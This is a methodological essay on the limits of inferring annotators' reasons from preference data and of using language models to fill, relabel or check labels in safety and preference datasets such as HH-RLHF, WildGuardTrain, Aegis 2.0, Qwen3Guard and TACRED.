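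A team may still want the stricter standard, for example to select comments for a human moderator to check. The team should then describe the result as a rule applied to the features annotators reported, because the annotators never judged whether the comments broke the code.

### From choices to values

Feature reports at least concern the same features that the code prohibits. A choice between two replies records only which reply was chosen, so anyone who wants to find values in it has to supply their own list of values.

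For *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) built their list of values by searching nine journals of philosophy, ethics and science studies for the phrase "human value". They narrowed the results to 120 articles, identified the main value each discussed, and grouped the values into seven categories. Five researchers then coded 6,501 preferences from HH-RLHF by dominant value. The most common were "Information Seeking", meaning the pursuit of information for immediate use (37%), and "Wisdom/Knowledge", meaning learning for deeper understanding (31%). "Justice/Human & Animal Rights" was the least common, at 3%.

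Before the main round of coding, the five researchers discussed the categories at length and then independently coded the same 200 preferences. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is high for such abstract categories and shows that they read the taxonomy alike. But they had only the text and no access to the original crowdworkers' thinking, so their agreement doesn't show that the workers chose replies for those values.

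In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to rob a dentist and the chatbot replies that this is a bad idea and a crime. The five coders filed the exchange under "Duty & Accountability", which they could all agree on without learning anything about the worker's motives. In the red-team part of HH-RLHF, the "chosen" reply is also the one the worker did not pick, although Obi and colleagues describe the workers as choosing the more "helpful and harmless" reply.

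The researchers next trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the coded preferences and used it to classify all of HH-RLHF. They checked 500 of its classifications across the datasets they studied and judged 84% correct. The classifier therefore extends the coders' labels reasonably well, but its results suggest that those labels are only weakly related to the workers' choices.

| Value assigned by the classifier | Share of "chosen" texts | Share of "rejected" texts |
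|---|---|---|
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information Seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice/Human & Animal Rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

If the labels captured why workers preferred one reply, these columns should differ. Differences within individual pairs could cancel out in the totals, but a simpler explanation is that the label mostly describes the conversation before the last reply, which both texts in a pair share. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each text, or about 100 words. If those were the first 128 tokens, as is usual, they didn't include the competing replies in longer conversations.

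For another dataset, WebGPT Comparisons, the researchers assigned value labels to each question together with the first of its two answers, regardless of which answer people had preferred. The labels therefore cannot show why people chose one answer over the other.

The method works better as an audit of content. While coding, the researchers found "chosen" replies that nobody should train on, including one that proposed renaming women in response to a question about making society worse for them. They advise treating the classifier's labels as pointers and acknowledge that a different taxonomy would give different results.

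*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) similarly sorts 41,787 examples from three preference datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, by the kind of claim under discussion. HH-RLHF is mostly about facts, while Community Alignment contains more about morals, relationships and how people see themselves. These findings describe the conversations, so anyone can check them against the text without knowing why an annotator chose a reply.

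### What counts as recovering a reason

Suppose a user asks for a cheap weekend in Lisbon. Reply A is a short list of hostels, and reply B is a long paragraph about an eco-friendly hotel that costs too much. An annotator chooses A. The rules "prefer lists", "prefer short replies", "prefer replies within the budget" and "avoid talk of sustainability" all predict this choice.

The annotator's reason is the feature that made the difference. If it was the budget, the annotator might have switched to B had the hotel been cheap, but would still have chosen A had the list been rewritten as a paragraph. The old record contains only one choice between two fixed replies, so it doesn't show what the annotator would have done in either case. More choices by the same person would help only if the features sometimes appeared separately, as in a list of hotels that is over budget. An inferred reason can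 therefore predict old choices very well and still be wrong.

People who make the same choice can also have different reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Checking each annotator's consistency won't reveal this, because all three may apply their own meaning consistently. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), which compares annotators' written explanations, likewise concludes that the same label doesn't imply the same reasoning. It covers only a few annotators, and some of the variation may be in wording or detail rather than reasoning.

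Annotators may have made some choices for no reason worth recovering. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic survey study in which people answered the same political questions months apart and often gave essentially random answers. An annotator choosing between two routine greetings may also be choosing almost at random, but a method that explains every pair will still produce a reason for that choice.

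### Principles that reproduce choices

Findeis and colleagues' method, Inverse Constitutional AI, infers principles from preference pairs and keeps those that best reproduce people's choices. The researchers remove near-duplicates, then have a model apply each principle to the pairs. For each pair, the model either votes for a reply or marks the principle as irrelevant. The researchers then rank the principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

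The researchers tested the final list of principles by giving it to a model and counting how many human choices the model reproduced. On a dataset of general preferences, GPT-4o did about as well without the list as with it, because its choices already mostly matched the annotators'. The researchers therefore reversed every label and inferred new principles from 65 reversed pairs. With these principles, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels on 65 new pairs, compared with 27% without them.

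This is good evidence that the method can find patterns a model would not have predicted on its own. It also shows that a principle can predict choices successfully without being anyone's reason for them, since no annotator had made the reversed choices. Findeis and colleagues state that they cannot validate whether annotators used the principles, and their software displays a warning to this effect whenever it generates a list.

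*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how replies differ before considering which ones people chose. The researchers convert each reply in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder describes the difference using 32 features, about four of which are active in any one pair. A language model reads example pairs and gives each feature a name, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that name to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep only features whose names match the network's scores significantly better than chance.

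Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × z + c × ℓ))

Here z is the feature's score for the pair, which is positive if A has more of the feature and negative if B does, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The constant a accounts for any general tendency to pick the first reply. A positive b means people tend to choose replies with more of the feature, after adjusting for length.

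The researchers measured how well all the features together predict choices using AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 and an ordinary reward model 0.766, so a few readable features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

Movva and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring people's reasons, using the written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had given for their choices. Across 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

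The 27-point difference shows that the features often correspond to things people mention. But the network identifies active features from the replies without using the choice, so the test shows only that annotators often mention real differences between the replies, not that the method can pick out the difference that decided the choice. The researchers also note that written explanations are imperfect evidence of reasons, because people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately.

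One of their results shows how an inferred reason can mislead. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than other replies, after allowing for length. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. "Avoid going off topic" fits the choices at least as well as "avoid sustainability", but the two rules would lead to opposite replies to someone who asked how to travel with lower emissions.

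An average preference can also be wrong for a particular annotator. Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Recording the average preference as the reason for every choice would misdescribe those annotators.

HH-RLHF stores its red-team labels in reverse, which causes a different problem. Movva and colleagues report that annotators disfavoured replies that engaged with violent or illegal requests, by 14 points. Most such requests presumably come from the red-team part, so the workers probably actually picked the replies that engaged.

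### Rubrics that pass their own test

More recent work turns preference pairs into rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging replies to a particular prompt. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the prompt, both replies and the label. The model writes "hard rules" taken from the prompt, such as a word limit, and broader "principles" that distinguish the better reply. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model's choice doesn't match the label.

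This filter removes rubrics that contradict the label, but it lets many others through. If the model's choices match the labels on 75% of pairs without a rubric, a rubric too vague to change those choices will also pass 75% of the time. In the Lisbon example, all four explanations would pass if the model applied them correctly, although they may not all have mattered to the annotator.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) more modestly calls a similar check a "weak safeguard" against a model reinforcing its own errors. Its method generates five candidate rubrics for each pair and refines or discards those that fail. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one will pass. If five irrelevant rubrics each had an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one would pass 97% of the time.

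*CDRRM* (2026) has a model list the differences between two replies and then write a rubric. It makes a stronger claim for these rubrics, that they are aligned with the "core rationale of human preference judgments". However, its filter again checks only whether a model using the rubric reaches the recorded label. A rubric can pass this check without matching the annotators' reasons, because many rationales can lead to the same verdict.

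Testing a criterion against many of one person's choices is more demanding. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026), a model generates criteria from a sample of a user's history and keeps those that hold consistently across it. This method would eliminate "avoid talk of sustainability" if the user had often chosen replies that discussed it. But it could not tell whether the user preferred lists or short replies if every list in the sample was also the shorter reply.

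Some of the pairs behind these rubrics were not labeled by people. Liu and colleagues drew partly on UltraFeedback, whose scores come from GPT-4. For two other sources, in science and medicine, they had models write several replies and used reward models to select the best and worst. A rubric for one of these pairs may be useful, but it cannot recover a human annotator's reason for the choice.

Experts can also write rubrics that predict people's choices between replies they haven't seen themselves. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote criteria from 1,147 prompts alone. One prompt was a request for a walking tour for elderly people, which implies rest breaks and accessible routes. Judging models matched the recorded human preferences about 27 percentage points more often with the experts' rubrics than with model-written ones. The researchers had selected difficult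 pairs, including many whose worse reply was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

The experts were describing what a good answer needs, so their success is a reason to value their criteria but not to attribute those criteria to the people who made the original choices. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly finds that generated medical rubrics capture some of the general intent of human-written ones but miss their detailed clinical criteria. Comparisons like these measure whether a model can write a good rubric. To measure whether it recovered an annotator's reason, researchers would need that annotator's own account, or that annotator's choices between replies that differ in one feature at a time.

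### When the reason need not be the annotator's

An inferred reason is often useful even when it isn't the annotator's own. Findeis and colleagues found that, in Chatbot Arena, the principle of choosing an "overly lengthy" reply agreed with about 57% of the choices it applied to. Few users would give excessive length as their reason, and some were probably rewarding detail. A reward model trained on those choices could still learn to favour length, so a developer has good reason to investigate.

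Inferred reasons can also improve training. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics and judge replies with them, and it averaged 70.1 across preference tests. The best comparable reward model scored 61.7, and the same base model scored 57.7 when it used its own rubrics without this training. For someone choosing a reward model, these results matter more than whether any annotator had the criteria in mind.

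Movva and colleagues used an inferred feature to change labels. Chatbot Arena's users strongly disfavoured refusals and often chose a reply with unsafe content instead. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of the votes in which this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the changed labels. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its results on other abilities did not change significantly. The intervention only needed the feature to find the right pairs, so it would have worked equally well if users had disliked the refusals for their tone.

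But the reversed labels record the researchers' view that the refusal should have won, rather than the users' votes. Anyone who later studies what Chatbot Arena users wanted needs to know which labels changed.

Whether a team may make such a change depends on why it consulted people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgment, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who have their own authority as representatives of the public. If the voters stood in for designers who want toxic requests refused, reversing a vote for toxic content corrects a failure to apply the designers' standard. If the voters had authority, reversing the vote overrules them, and the team has to justify that decision openly instead of calling it data cleaning.

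An annotator's actual reason matters most when the claim is about people. Findeis and colleagues inferred principles for two groups of annotators born in different regions, using 30 pairs for one group and 80 for the other. The first group appeared to prefer concise replies, while the lists for the second often asked for more detail. Because they had so few pairs, they tested the principles on the same choices they had inferred them from. They warn that several explanations may fit such data and that someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice. A developer could reasonably treat the result as a hypothesis and offer users a setting for shorter replies, but would need to ask people from a region why they chose the replies they did before reporting that they chose them for being short.

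## Models that fill in the missing labels

When a new schema has a field that nobody recorded, a model usually supplies the value. Depending on the pipeline, the filled label may be a predicted rating, a default value, a disagreement between two classifiers or a vote among language models.

### Ratings for replies that nobody rated

*HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes SteerLM, a method for training a chatbot on rated replies. A model called an attribute predictor learns from replies that people have scored on qualities such as correctness, and then scores the replies in another dataset. The chatbot trains on those replies and their predicted scores, so a developer can later request a reply with high correctness and low verbosity. In an optional last step, the chatbot writes more training replies, but the researchers dropped this step because it brought little benefit.

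About 200 annotators in the United States produced HelpSteer's 37,120 rated samples. They scored replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using written criteria for each level. The researchers also used Open Assistant, an older dataset in which volunteers rated replies on a five-point scale for quality, creativity and humour. The researchers rescaled its labels to run from 0 to 4, pooled the two datasets and trained one predictor to give nine scores: the five from HelpSteer, plus quality, creativity, humour and toxicity from Open Assistant.

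Rescaling gives two sets of ratings the same range, but it doesn't correct for differences in how generous the raters were. The average quality score in Open Assistant was 2.57, and the average helpfulness score in HelpSteer was 2.79. HelpSteer's replies may have been better, its annotators may have been more lenient, or annotators may tend to give higher scores for "helpfulness" than for "quality". Only a bridge sample could distinguish between these explanations. Wang and colleagues consider quality the closest match to helpfulness, but they sensibly kept the two as separate outputs.

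They then trained the chatbot on Open Assistant alone, using the predictor's scores for its replies, including scores for correctness and coherence that no volunteer had given. The predictor had learned to score these two qualities from HelpSteer, which is rather different from Open Assistant. HelpSteer's prompts average about 2,490 characters, against 400 in Open Assistant, because many include a text to summarise or rewrite, and a single model wrote all of its replies. A predictor that is accurate on HelpSteer may be less accurate on short chats.

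The five HelpSteer scores also overlap, so they contain less information than five independent scores would. Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.8525, so correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (0.8525²). Adding the other three attributes raises this to only 73.0%. A model could therefore predict correctness fairly well by reusing its helpfulness prediction.

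This may not matter for SteerLM, which only requires scores that put replies in roughly the right order. The finished chatbot scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a test graded by GPT-4. That was the best result at the time for an open model trained without data from a stronger one. But the predicted score doesn't show how correct the volunteers found a reply. Wang and colleagues find it hard to trust GPT-4's ratings when nobody has checked them against people's, and the same standard applies to their predictor.

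### Harm categories on top of a safety label

*GLiGuard* describes a small guard model trained on WildGuardTrain, a set of 86,759 prompts and prompt–reply pairs. The older dataset records whether each prompt and reply is safe and whether the reply is a refusal. The GLiGuard team kept these labels and added two fields. For each unsafe item, GPT-4.1 read the text and its safety label and picked one of 14 harm categories. For each unsafe prompt, it also picked one of 11 jailbreak strategies, which are ways to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, such as wrapping a request in a role-play. Safe items got "benign" in both fields by default, without a model rereading them.

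Most of the original labels came from models, although the GLiGuard team calls them human-annotated. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 87% of the dataset's items are synthetic, with labels taken from the instructions given to the generating model and from GPT-4's classifications. OpenAI's automatic moderation tool labelled another 2%. The remaining 11% are human-written prompts from older collections, including HH-RLHF. People also labelled a sample of 500 items to check GPT-4's labels, and their labels matched GPT-4's for 92% of prompt-harm labels, 82% of reply-harm labels and 95% of refusal labels.

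Errors in the old safety label carry over into the new category. The GLiGuard team found some doubtful labels in its test benchmarks, and two of them show how the rule would affect similar mistakes in training data. One benchmark marks a request for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number as unsafe. GPT-4.1 would have to assign it a harm category, probably "PII exposure" (the leaking of personal information), and a later reader would see two fields that appear to confirm each other. Another prompt, "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", is labelled "safe", so the default would make its category "benign" without any model reviewing it.

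An 82% agreement rate means 180 disputed labels in every 1,000 replies. If half of these were harmless replies marked unsafe and half were harmful replies marked safe, the pipeline would assign harm categories to 90 harmless replies and leave 90 harmful ones without any.

The jailbreak field has a bigger problem, which would exist even if every old label were correct. The GLiGuard team describes the new labels of safe items as "deterministic". That is reasonable for harm categories, since a safe prompt has no harm to categorise. But a safe prompt can still use jailbreak tactics. Rao and colleagues deliberately included harmless requests rewritten with such tactics, so that a guard model would learn not to reject a prompt for its style alone.

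| Synthetic prompts in WildGuardTrain | Number | Written with jailbreak tactics? | Strategy under the filling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, direct | 16,513 | No | One of 11 strategies |
| Harmful, disguised | 15,778 | Yes | One of 11 strategies |
| Harmless, direct | 6,017 | No | "Benign" |
| Harmless, disguised | 15,750 | Yes | "Benign" |

The field largely repeats the safety label. The rule assigns "benign" to half of the prompts that use jailbreak tactics. As the paper describes it, the instruction to GPT-4.1 also has no "none" option for a harmful prompt that uses no tactic. If GPT-4.1 followed the instruction, the field is wrong about whether the prompt uses a tactic for about 60% of these prompts.

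This is less damaging in a guard model than in a study of jailbreaks. One of GLiGuard's optional rules treats any predicted strategy as a reason to block a prompt, and harmless role-play should not trigger it. A researcher who used the same field to count how often people try role-play would get a badly wrong answer.

Filled labels can also change the verdict they came from. In GLiGuard's standard set-up, a predicted harm category turns a "safe" verdict into "unsafe". The team measured the effect using F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags. The rule raised F1 from 95.8 to 99.0 on HarmBench, a set of clearly harmful prompts, and lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI Moderation, which contains more borderline ones. The average over five prompt benchmarks rose by 0.7 points, so the filled categories were of some use.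 But the benchmarks test only the final verdict, so the accuracy of the categories is unknown. The team describes the two added fields as weakly supervised.

### One verdict for a whole conversation

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) turns human labels for entire conversations into separate labels for the prompt and the reply. Twelve annotators had labeled the data, with at least three judging each item. The researchers gave each prompt the same label as its conversation. If the conversation was safe, they also marked the reply safe. If it was unsafe, three language models voted on the reply, since the chatbot might have refused a harmful request.

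The rule for safe conversations is sound, because a safe conversation can't contain an unsafe reply. The rule for prompts is weaker. In the invented exchange about the barking dog, it would mark the neighbour's innocent question unsafe because the chatbot's answer was unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues defend this by arguing that a prompt that draws out a harmful reply should count as unsafe. That definition is coherent for a guard model, but it makes the label depend on which chatbot answered as well as on the prompt, and a different chatbot might have suggested talking to the dog's owner.

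Using the models' votes to label replies clearly improved the guard model. When the researchers instead copied the conversation's label onto the reply, the guard model's F1 was 51.1 on WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies WildGuardTrain, and 52.1 on a set of replies to prompts that may only sound dangerous. With the votes, the scores were 75.3 and 78.9.

However, the choice of voters ties these labels to an earlier dataset. Ghosh and colleagues compared several models and eight wordings of the question, and kept the combination that best matched the WildGuard guard model's verdicts on 2,000 examples. Licensing restrictions prevented them from using WildGuard's verdicts directly. WildGuard was trained mainly on GPT-4's labels, so those labels influenced the new dataset indirectly, through WildGuard and then the voters. WildGuard later scored 83.5 on Aegis 2.0's test of replies, compared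 with 65.7 for another guard model, LlamaGuard3-8B. If the voters also labelled the replies in the test, as they apparently did, some of that lead came from choosing voters that agreed with WildGuard.

### Three kinds of middle label

Aegis 2.0's annotators could answer "Needs Caution" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". They were told to use it only when they weren't sure whether a text was toxic or didn't have enough context to decide. Of the 29,048 items that people labelled, 10,196 had a majority verdict of "safe", 15,012 of "unsafe" and 3,840 of "Needs Caution". For their experiments, Ghosh and colleagues counted "Needs Caution" as safe, which makes 52% of the items unsafe. Counting it as unsafe would raise that to 65%.

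Older datasets rarely have a middle option, so later teams have used models to add one. Alibaba's Qwen Team wanted a "controversial" class for content whose safety depends on the context or the policy (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The team had few examples of this class, so it split its training data into two halves. It used one half to train a strict model, which tends to answer "unsafe", and a loose model, which tends to answer "safe". Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked an item "controversial" if the models disagreed. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

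The two models differed in the proportions of safe and unsafe examples in their training data. In an idealised case, this does nothing except move the point at which a model decides to flag something. Let p be the probability of "unsafe" that a model would give an item after training on balanced data. If the team counts every unsafe example w times, the odds of "unsafe" are multiplied by w, and the model flags the item when

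p > 1 / (1 + w)

Doubling the weight of the unsafe examples (w = 2) lowers the threshold to 1/3, and doubling the weight of the safe ones (w = 1/2) raises it to 2/3. The two models disagree on items with p between 1/3 and 2/3, which are then labeled "controversial". Threefold weights would widen the range to between 1/4 and 3/4, so more items would be labeled controversial even though the annotators' judgments had not changed.

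A label made this way records where a classifier's decision changes when its training mix changes, and human disagreement is only one possible cause. If annotators split evenly on jokes about a politician, and their conflicting labels appear in the training data, p should end up near 1/2. But a prompt in unfamiliar slang may also get a p near 1/2, even if everyone who understands it finds it harmless. And if the annotators who labelled the jokes all followed one company's strict policy, the model will be confident about content that divides the public.

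The Qwen Team's account of the two models contradicts itself. In its preliminary experiments, doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, which agrees with the formula. But a few lines later, the team describes the strict model as the one trained with extra safe examples. One of these descriptions is probably reversed. The "controversial" labels would be the same either way, because the two models disagree on the same examples whichever one is called strict, but someone who wanted to build only a strict model could easily get a loose one.

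*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) based its middle label, "borderline", on a single model's repeated answers. The language model GLM-5.1 relabelled items from older safety datasets. If its verdict differed from the original label, it answered three more times, and the item became "borderline" if those answers were split.

| Dataset | Middle label | How an item gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Needs Caution | Most annotators chose it because they were unsure or lacked context |
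| Qwen3Guard | Controversial | Two classifiers with different training mixes disagreed |
| DT-Guard | Borderline | One model contradicted the old label, then gave inconsistent answers |

None of these directly measures how much people disagree. In Aegis 2.0, an item that two annotators called unsafe and one called safe is just labeled unsafe. Pooling the three datasets under one "borderline" label would mix human doubt with two kinds of model instability.

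### Where older benchmarks draw the line

Qwen3Guard's middle class, "controversial", is more convincing as a tool for comparing benchmarks. Most older benchmarks use only the labels safe and unsafe, so the Qwen Team tested its model in two modes. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe.

| Prompt benchmark | Strict F1 (8B model) | Loose F1 (8B model) |
|---|---|---|
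| Aegis (the first version) | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

The same model, with the same outputs, looks much better on Aegis in strict mode and much better on OpenAI Moderation in loose mode. Some algebra turns these scores into limits on how each benchmark treats the disputed items. Let u be the share of "controversial" items that the benchmark labels unsafe, k the number of controversial items, and S the number of items the benchmark labels unsafe plus the number that loose mode flags. Then

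u = F_strict / 2 + (F_strict − F_loose) × S / (2k)

For Aegis the last term is positive, so u must be above 0.914 / 2, or about 46%. For OpenAI Moderation it is negative, so u must be below 34%. A difference in policy is the more natural explanation for this gap, though part of it could arise because the benchmarks contain different prompts and Aegis's controversial items are more harmful. If the policies do differ, pooling the two benchmarks' old "unsafe" labels would combine two definitions.

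Benchmarks differ more on prompts than on replies. The Qwen Team suggests this is because some let borderline prompts through, on the assumption that the chatbot will handle them well, while others block them before they reach the chatbot. On replies, the 8B model's two scores differ by less than 2 points on six of seven benchmarks.

A benchmark can be lenient overall but stricter than others on one subject, in which case no single "strict" or "loose" setting will reproduce its labels. The GLiGuard team looked at a subset of its model's errors on OpenAI Moderation and found that every unsafe item the model had missed was a first-person account of an injury or of self-harm, such as a fall from a bicycle.

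The two modes also make it harder to compare Qwen3Guard with other guard models. Its 8B model has a headline average of 90.0 on seven prompt benchmarks, but this takes the better mode's score on each benchmark. With a fixed mode, the average is 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, slightly below the 87.0 of an older model, PolyGuard. The higher figure is fair for a user who already knows which policy to apply, but someone moderating a new website would first have to work that out.

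### When models relabel everything

DT-Guard's pipeline uses GLM-5.1 both to fill in missing labels and to review the safety label each item already has. Liu and colleagues started with 1.9 million items. They kept an item without further checks if GLM-5.1's label matched the original. If the labels differed and GLM-5.1 then gave the same new answer three times, experts reviewed the change. The researchers kept the item if the experts confirmed the new label and removed it otherwise.

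It is surprising that the dataset loses an item when an expert rejects the model's change because the original label was right. On such an item, two human judgments agree and a model is confidently wrong, so a guard model could learn a lot from it. Every "safe" or "unsafe" label that remains is one that GLM-5.1 also gave, so a new model can't learn from the dataset to avoid GLM-5.1's consistent mistakes. An error shared by the original label and GLM-5.1 also stays in the dataset, because no expert sees it.

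GLM-5.1 also filled in an intent field, whose values, "normal", "risky" and "attack", are defined mostly by content. "Normal" covers benign intent or a safe reply, "risky" means unsafe content without any attack technique, and "attack" means an unsafe prompt that uses one. The dog exchange would be "risky" because the reply is unsafe, although the user was only a tired neighbour. A researcher who took the dataset's 329,313 "risky" labels as evidence of what users wanted would be misled by the field's name.

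Adding the field during training did help a little, raising the average F1 of an early version of the guard model from 85.5 to 86.3 on prompts and from 84.7 to 84.8 on replies. A filled-in label can therefore be useful for training a classifier even when it doesn't measure what its name suggests.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* presents GuardZoo, a benchmark that replaces all the original labels on 32,460 items from nine older datasets. Its makers decided that mapping those labels onto a new list of 15 harm categories would introduce too much noise. Instead, three language models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) labelled each item independently. If all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories, that became the final label, which settled 20,133 items (62%). Human annotators decided the other 12,327.

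This avoids the problems of a conversion rule and uses people's time efficiently, because disagreement among models is a good sign that an item is hard. Using three companies' models also reduces the influence of any one company's policy. The paper calls GuardZoo a "unified, human-annotated benchmark", but only 38% of its items have human labels. Some of the rest had human labels in their original datasets, which the models' labels replaced.

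Agreement among three models would be very strong evidence if their mistakes were independent. If each wrongly judged 10% of items, all three would be wrong on only one in 1,000. But models trained on similar text, to follow similar safety rules, are likely to share some mistakes. Suppose all three make the same mistake on 3% of the items, or about 970. These labels would be accepted as unanimous and make up nearly 5% of the accepted total. GuardZoo describes a careful audit of its annotators, with a pilot batch of 200 conversations and then daily checks, but reports no accuracy figure for the labels on which the models agreed.

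The resulting benchmark uses two standards, since an easier item counts as unsafe if three commercial models labeled it unsafe, and a harder one if a trained annotator did. A guard model that imitates those three models will do well on the 20,133 easier items whether or not their labels are right. Users could at least report scores on the two parts separately if the released data recorded whether the models or an annotator had decided each label.

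### People who see the model's answer

Having people check a model's labels is only a partial safeguard, because the model's answers can influence theirs. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators worked on tasks with more than one reasonable answer. Annotators who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, which changed the distribution of labels compared with people working unaided. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster. Language models also scored higher against the assisted labels, so this kind of checking can make a model look more accurate than it is.

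The effect should be weaker for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a reply names a drug. It is more of a concern for severity and intent, where an annotator who would have chosen 2 may accept a suggested 3. This could have happened in DT-Guard, where experts confirmed or rejected labels that a model had proposed. GuardZoo's annotators had to "reconcile discrepancies" between the models, but the paper doesn't specify whether they saw the models' answers.

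People who aren't swayed by a model's suggestions can still produce labels that favour the model if they check only the labels that differ from its own. For WildGuardTest, three annotators labelled each of 1,725 prompt–reply pairs, and Rao and colleagues took the majority verdict. They then ran GPT-4 on the same pairs and inspected those where its verdict differed from the majority's. Any verdict they changed therefore moved towards GPT-4's.

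Suppose the annotators and GPT-4 agree on 900 of 1,000 items and are both wrong on 40 of those. On the other 100, the annotators are right 60 times and GPT-4 is right 40 times. A perfect review of the 100 disagreements raises the accuracy of the labels from 92% to 96%. But GPT-4 now matches 940 of the 1,000 labels, although it is right on only 900 items, because it shares all 40 remaining errors. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements in the same way would have shown how common such errors are.

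### Why teams fill labels anyway

The most practical argument for using models to fill in missing labels is coverage, since most of these fields would stay empty if only humans could label them. DT-Guard's final dataset has 811,897 items, so human labels for one new field would cost more than $800,000 at Lambert's prices.

Models can also be more consistent than a changing group of annotators. Aegis 2.0's annotators agreed about 74% of the time, despite training and regular audits. One model with one written definition can apply the same standard to every item from nine old datasets, which makes the datasets easier to compare. It can apply a bad definition just as consistently, but a team can correct the definition and run the model again.

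The best defence of using models to fill in missing labels is their measured accuracy, which is good in some cases. The Qwen Team's voting models reached an F1 above 0.9 against safety labels from people. GPT-4 agreed with people less often, 82% of the time, on whether replies in WildGuardTrain were harmful, but people find this question hard too. On WildGuardTest, the annotators' agreement on the same question had a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If harmful and harmless replies were equally common, two annotators would agree on 75% of items. If their errors were also independent, a fourth annotator would match the majority of the other three about 81% of the time. By this rough standard, GPT-4 did about as well as one more person would have.

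An accuracy figure applies only to the field and the kind of item that people checked. Good agreement on safety verdicts is little evidence that the harm categories are accurate, especially rare ones, whose counts even a small error rate can inflate. Checking a random sample of 30 synthetic prompts would have been enough to reveal errors in GLiGuard's jailbreak strategy labels. If GPT-4.1 followed its instruction, about 18 of the 30 would have been labeled with a strategy they didn't use, or labeled "benign" despite using one.

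## Re-annotation: old mistakes or changed definitions

When people label old items a second time, some of the new labels differ from the old ones, and the labels alone don't show why. Suppose a moderator once marked a reply unsafe and a new annotator marks it safe. One of them may have chosen the wrong label by accident, or the second team may define "unsafe" more narrowly. The moderator may have been unsure and had no way to record that. Or the two people may understand the question in the same way and disagree about the answer. Researchers often report such differences as the old dataset's error rate, which treats all of them as mistakes in the old labels.

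Researchers have relabelled TACRED, a language dataset, in enough detail to separate some of these causes. Each of its 106,264 sentences has two marked words or phrases, and the label is the relation between them. In "John Doe lives in Miami", for example, the relation between Doe and Miami is city of residence. The schema has 41 relations plus "no relation", which is the label on about 80% of the sentences.

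### Two quality checks that fit together

TACRED's makers checked 300 random sentences and judged 93.3% of the crowdworkers' labels correct. Three years later, *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) reported on a review of about 5,000 sentences from the development and test sets, chosen because at least half of 49 models disagreed with their labels. Trained annotators found that more than half of these labels needed changing.

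The two results are compatible. The annotators changed 960 labels on hard test sentences, which is 6.2% of all 15,509 test sentences, and the first check implied an error rate of 6.7%. The true rate is probably higher than either figure, because the annotators also changed 8.9% of labels in a comparison group of easy test sentences. But that group isn't representative of the rest of the test set, since 95% of its sentences had a relation and most TACRED sentences have none.

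Selecting sentences this way finds mistakes efficiently, because good models will fail to reproduce a wrong label. But it also means that the error rate among the selected sentences can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole dataset. Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, give an extreme example. They had 13 people relabel 800 photographs of faces, 100 for each of eight expressions, which a trained annotator had picked because they looked confusing. The new votes differed from the old labels 83% of the time. Votes unrelated to the old labels would have differed 87.5% of the time, so agreement was only slightly better than chance. Because the photographs were chosen for being confusing, this result can't be extended to the dataset's other 419,000 images.

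Alt and colleagues kept TACRED's original guidelines, so changed definitions should explain little of their result, but they did give annotators more options. The original crowdworkers chose from relations that fitted the types of the two phrases, such as a person and a city. The new annotators also saw the relations the models had predicted and could give a sentence two labels.

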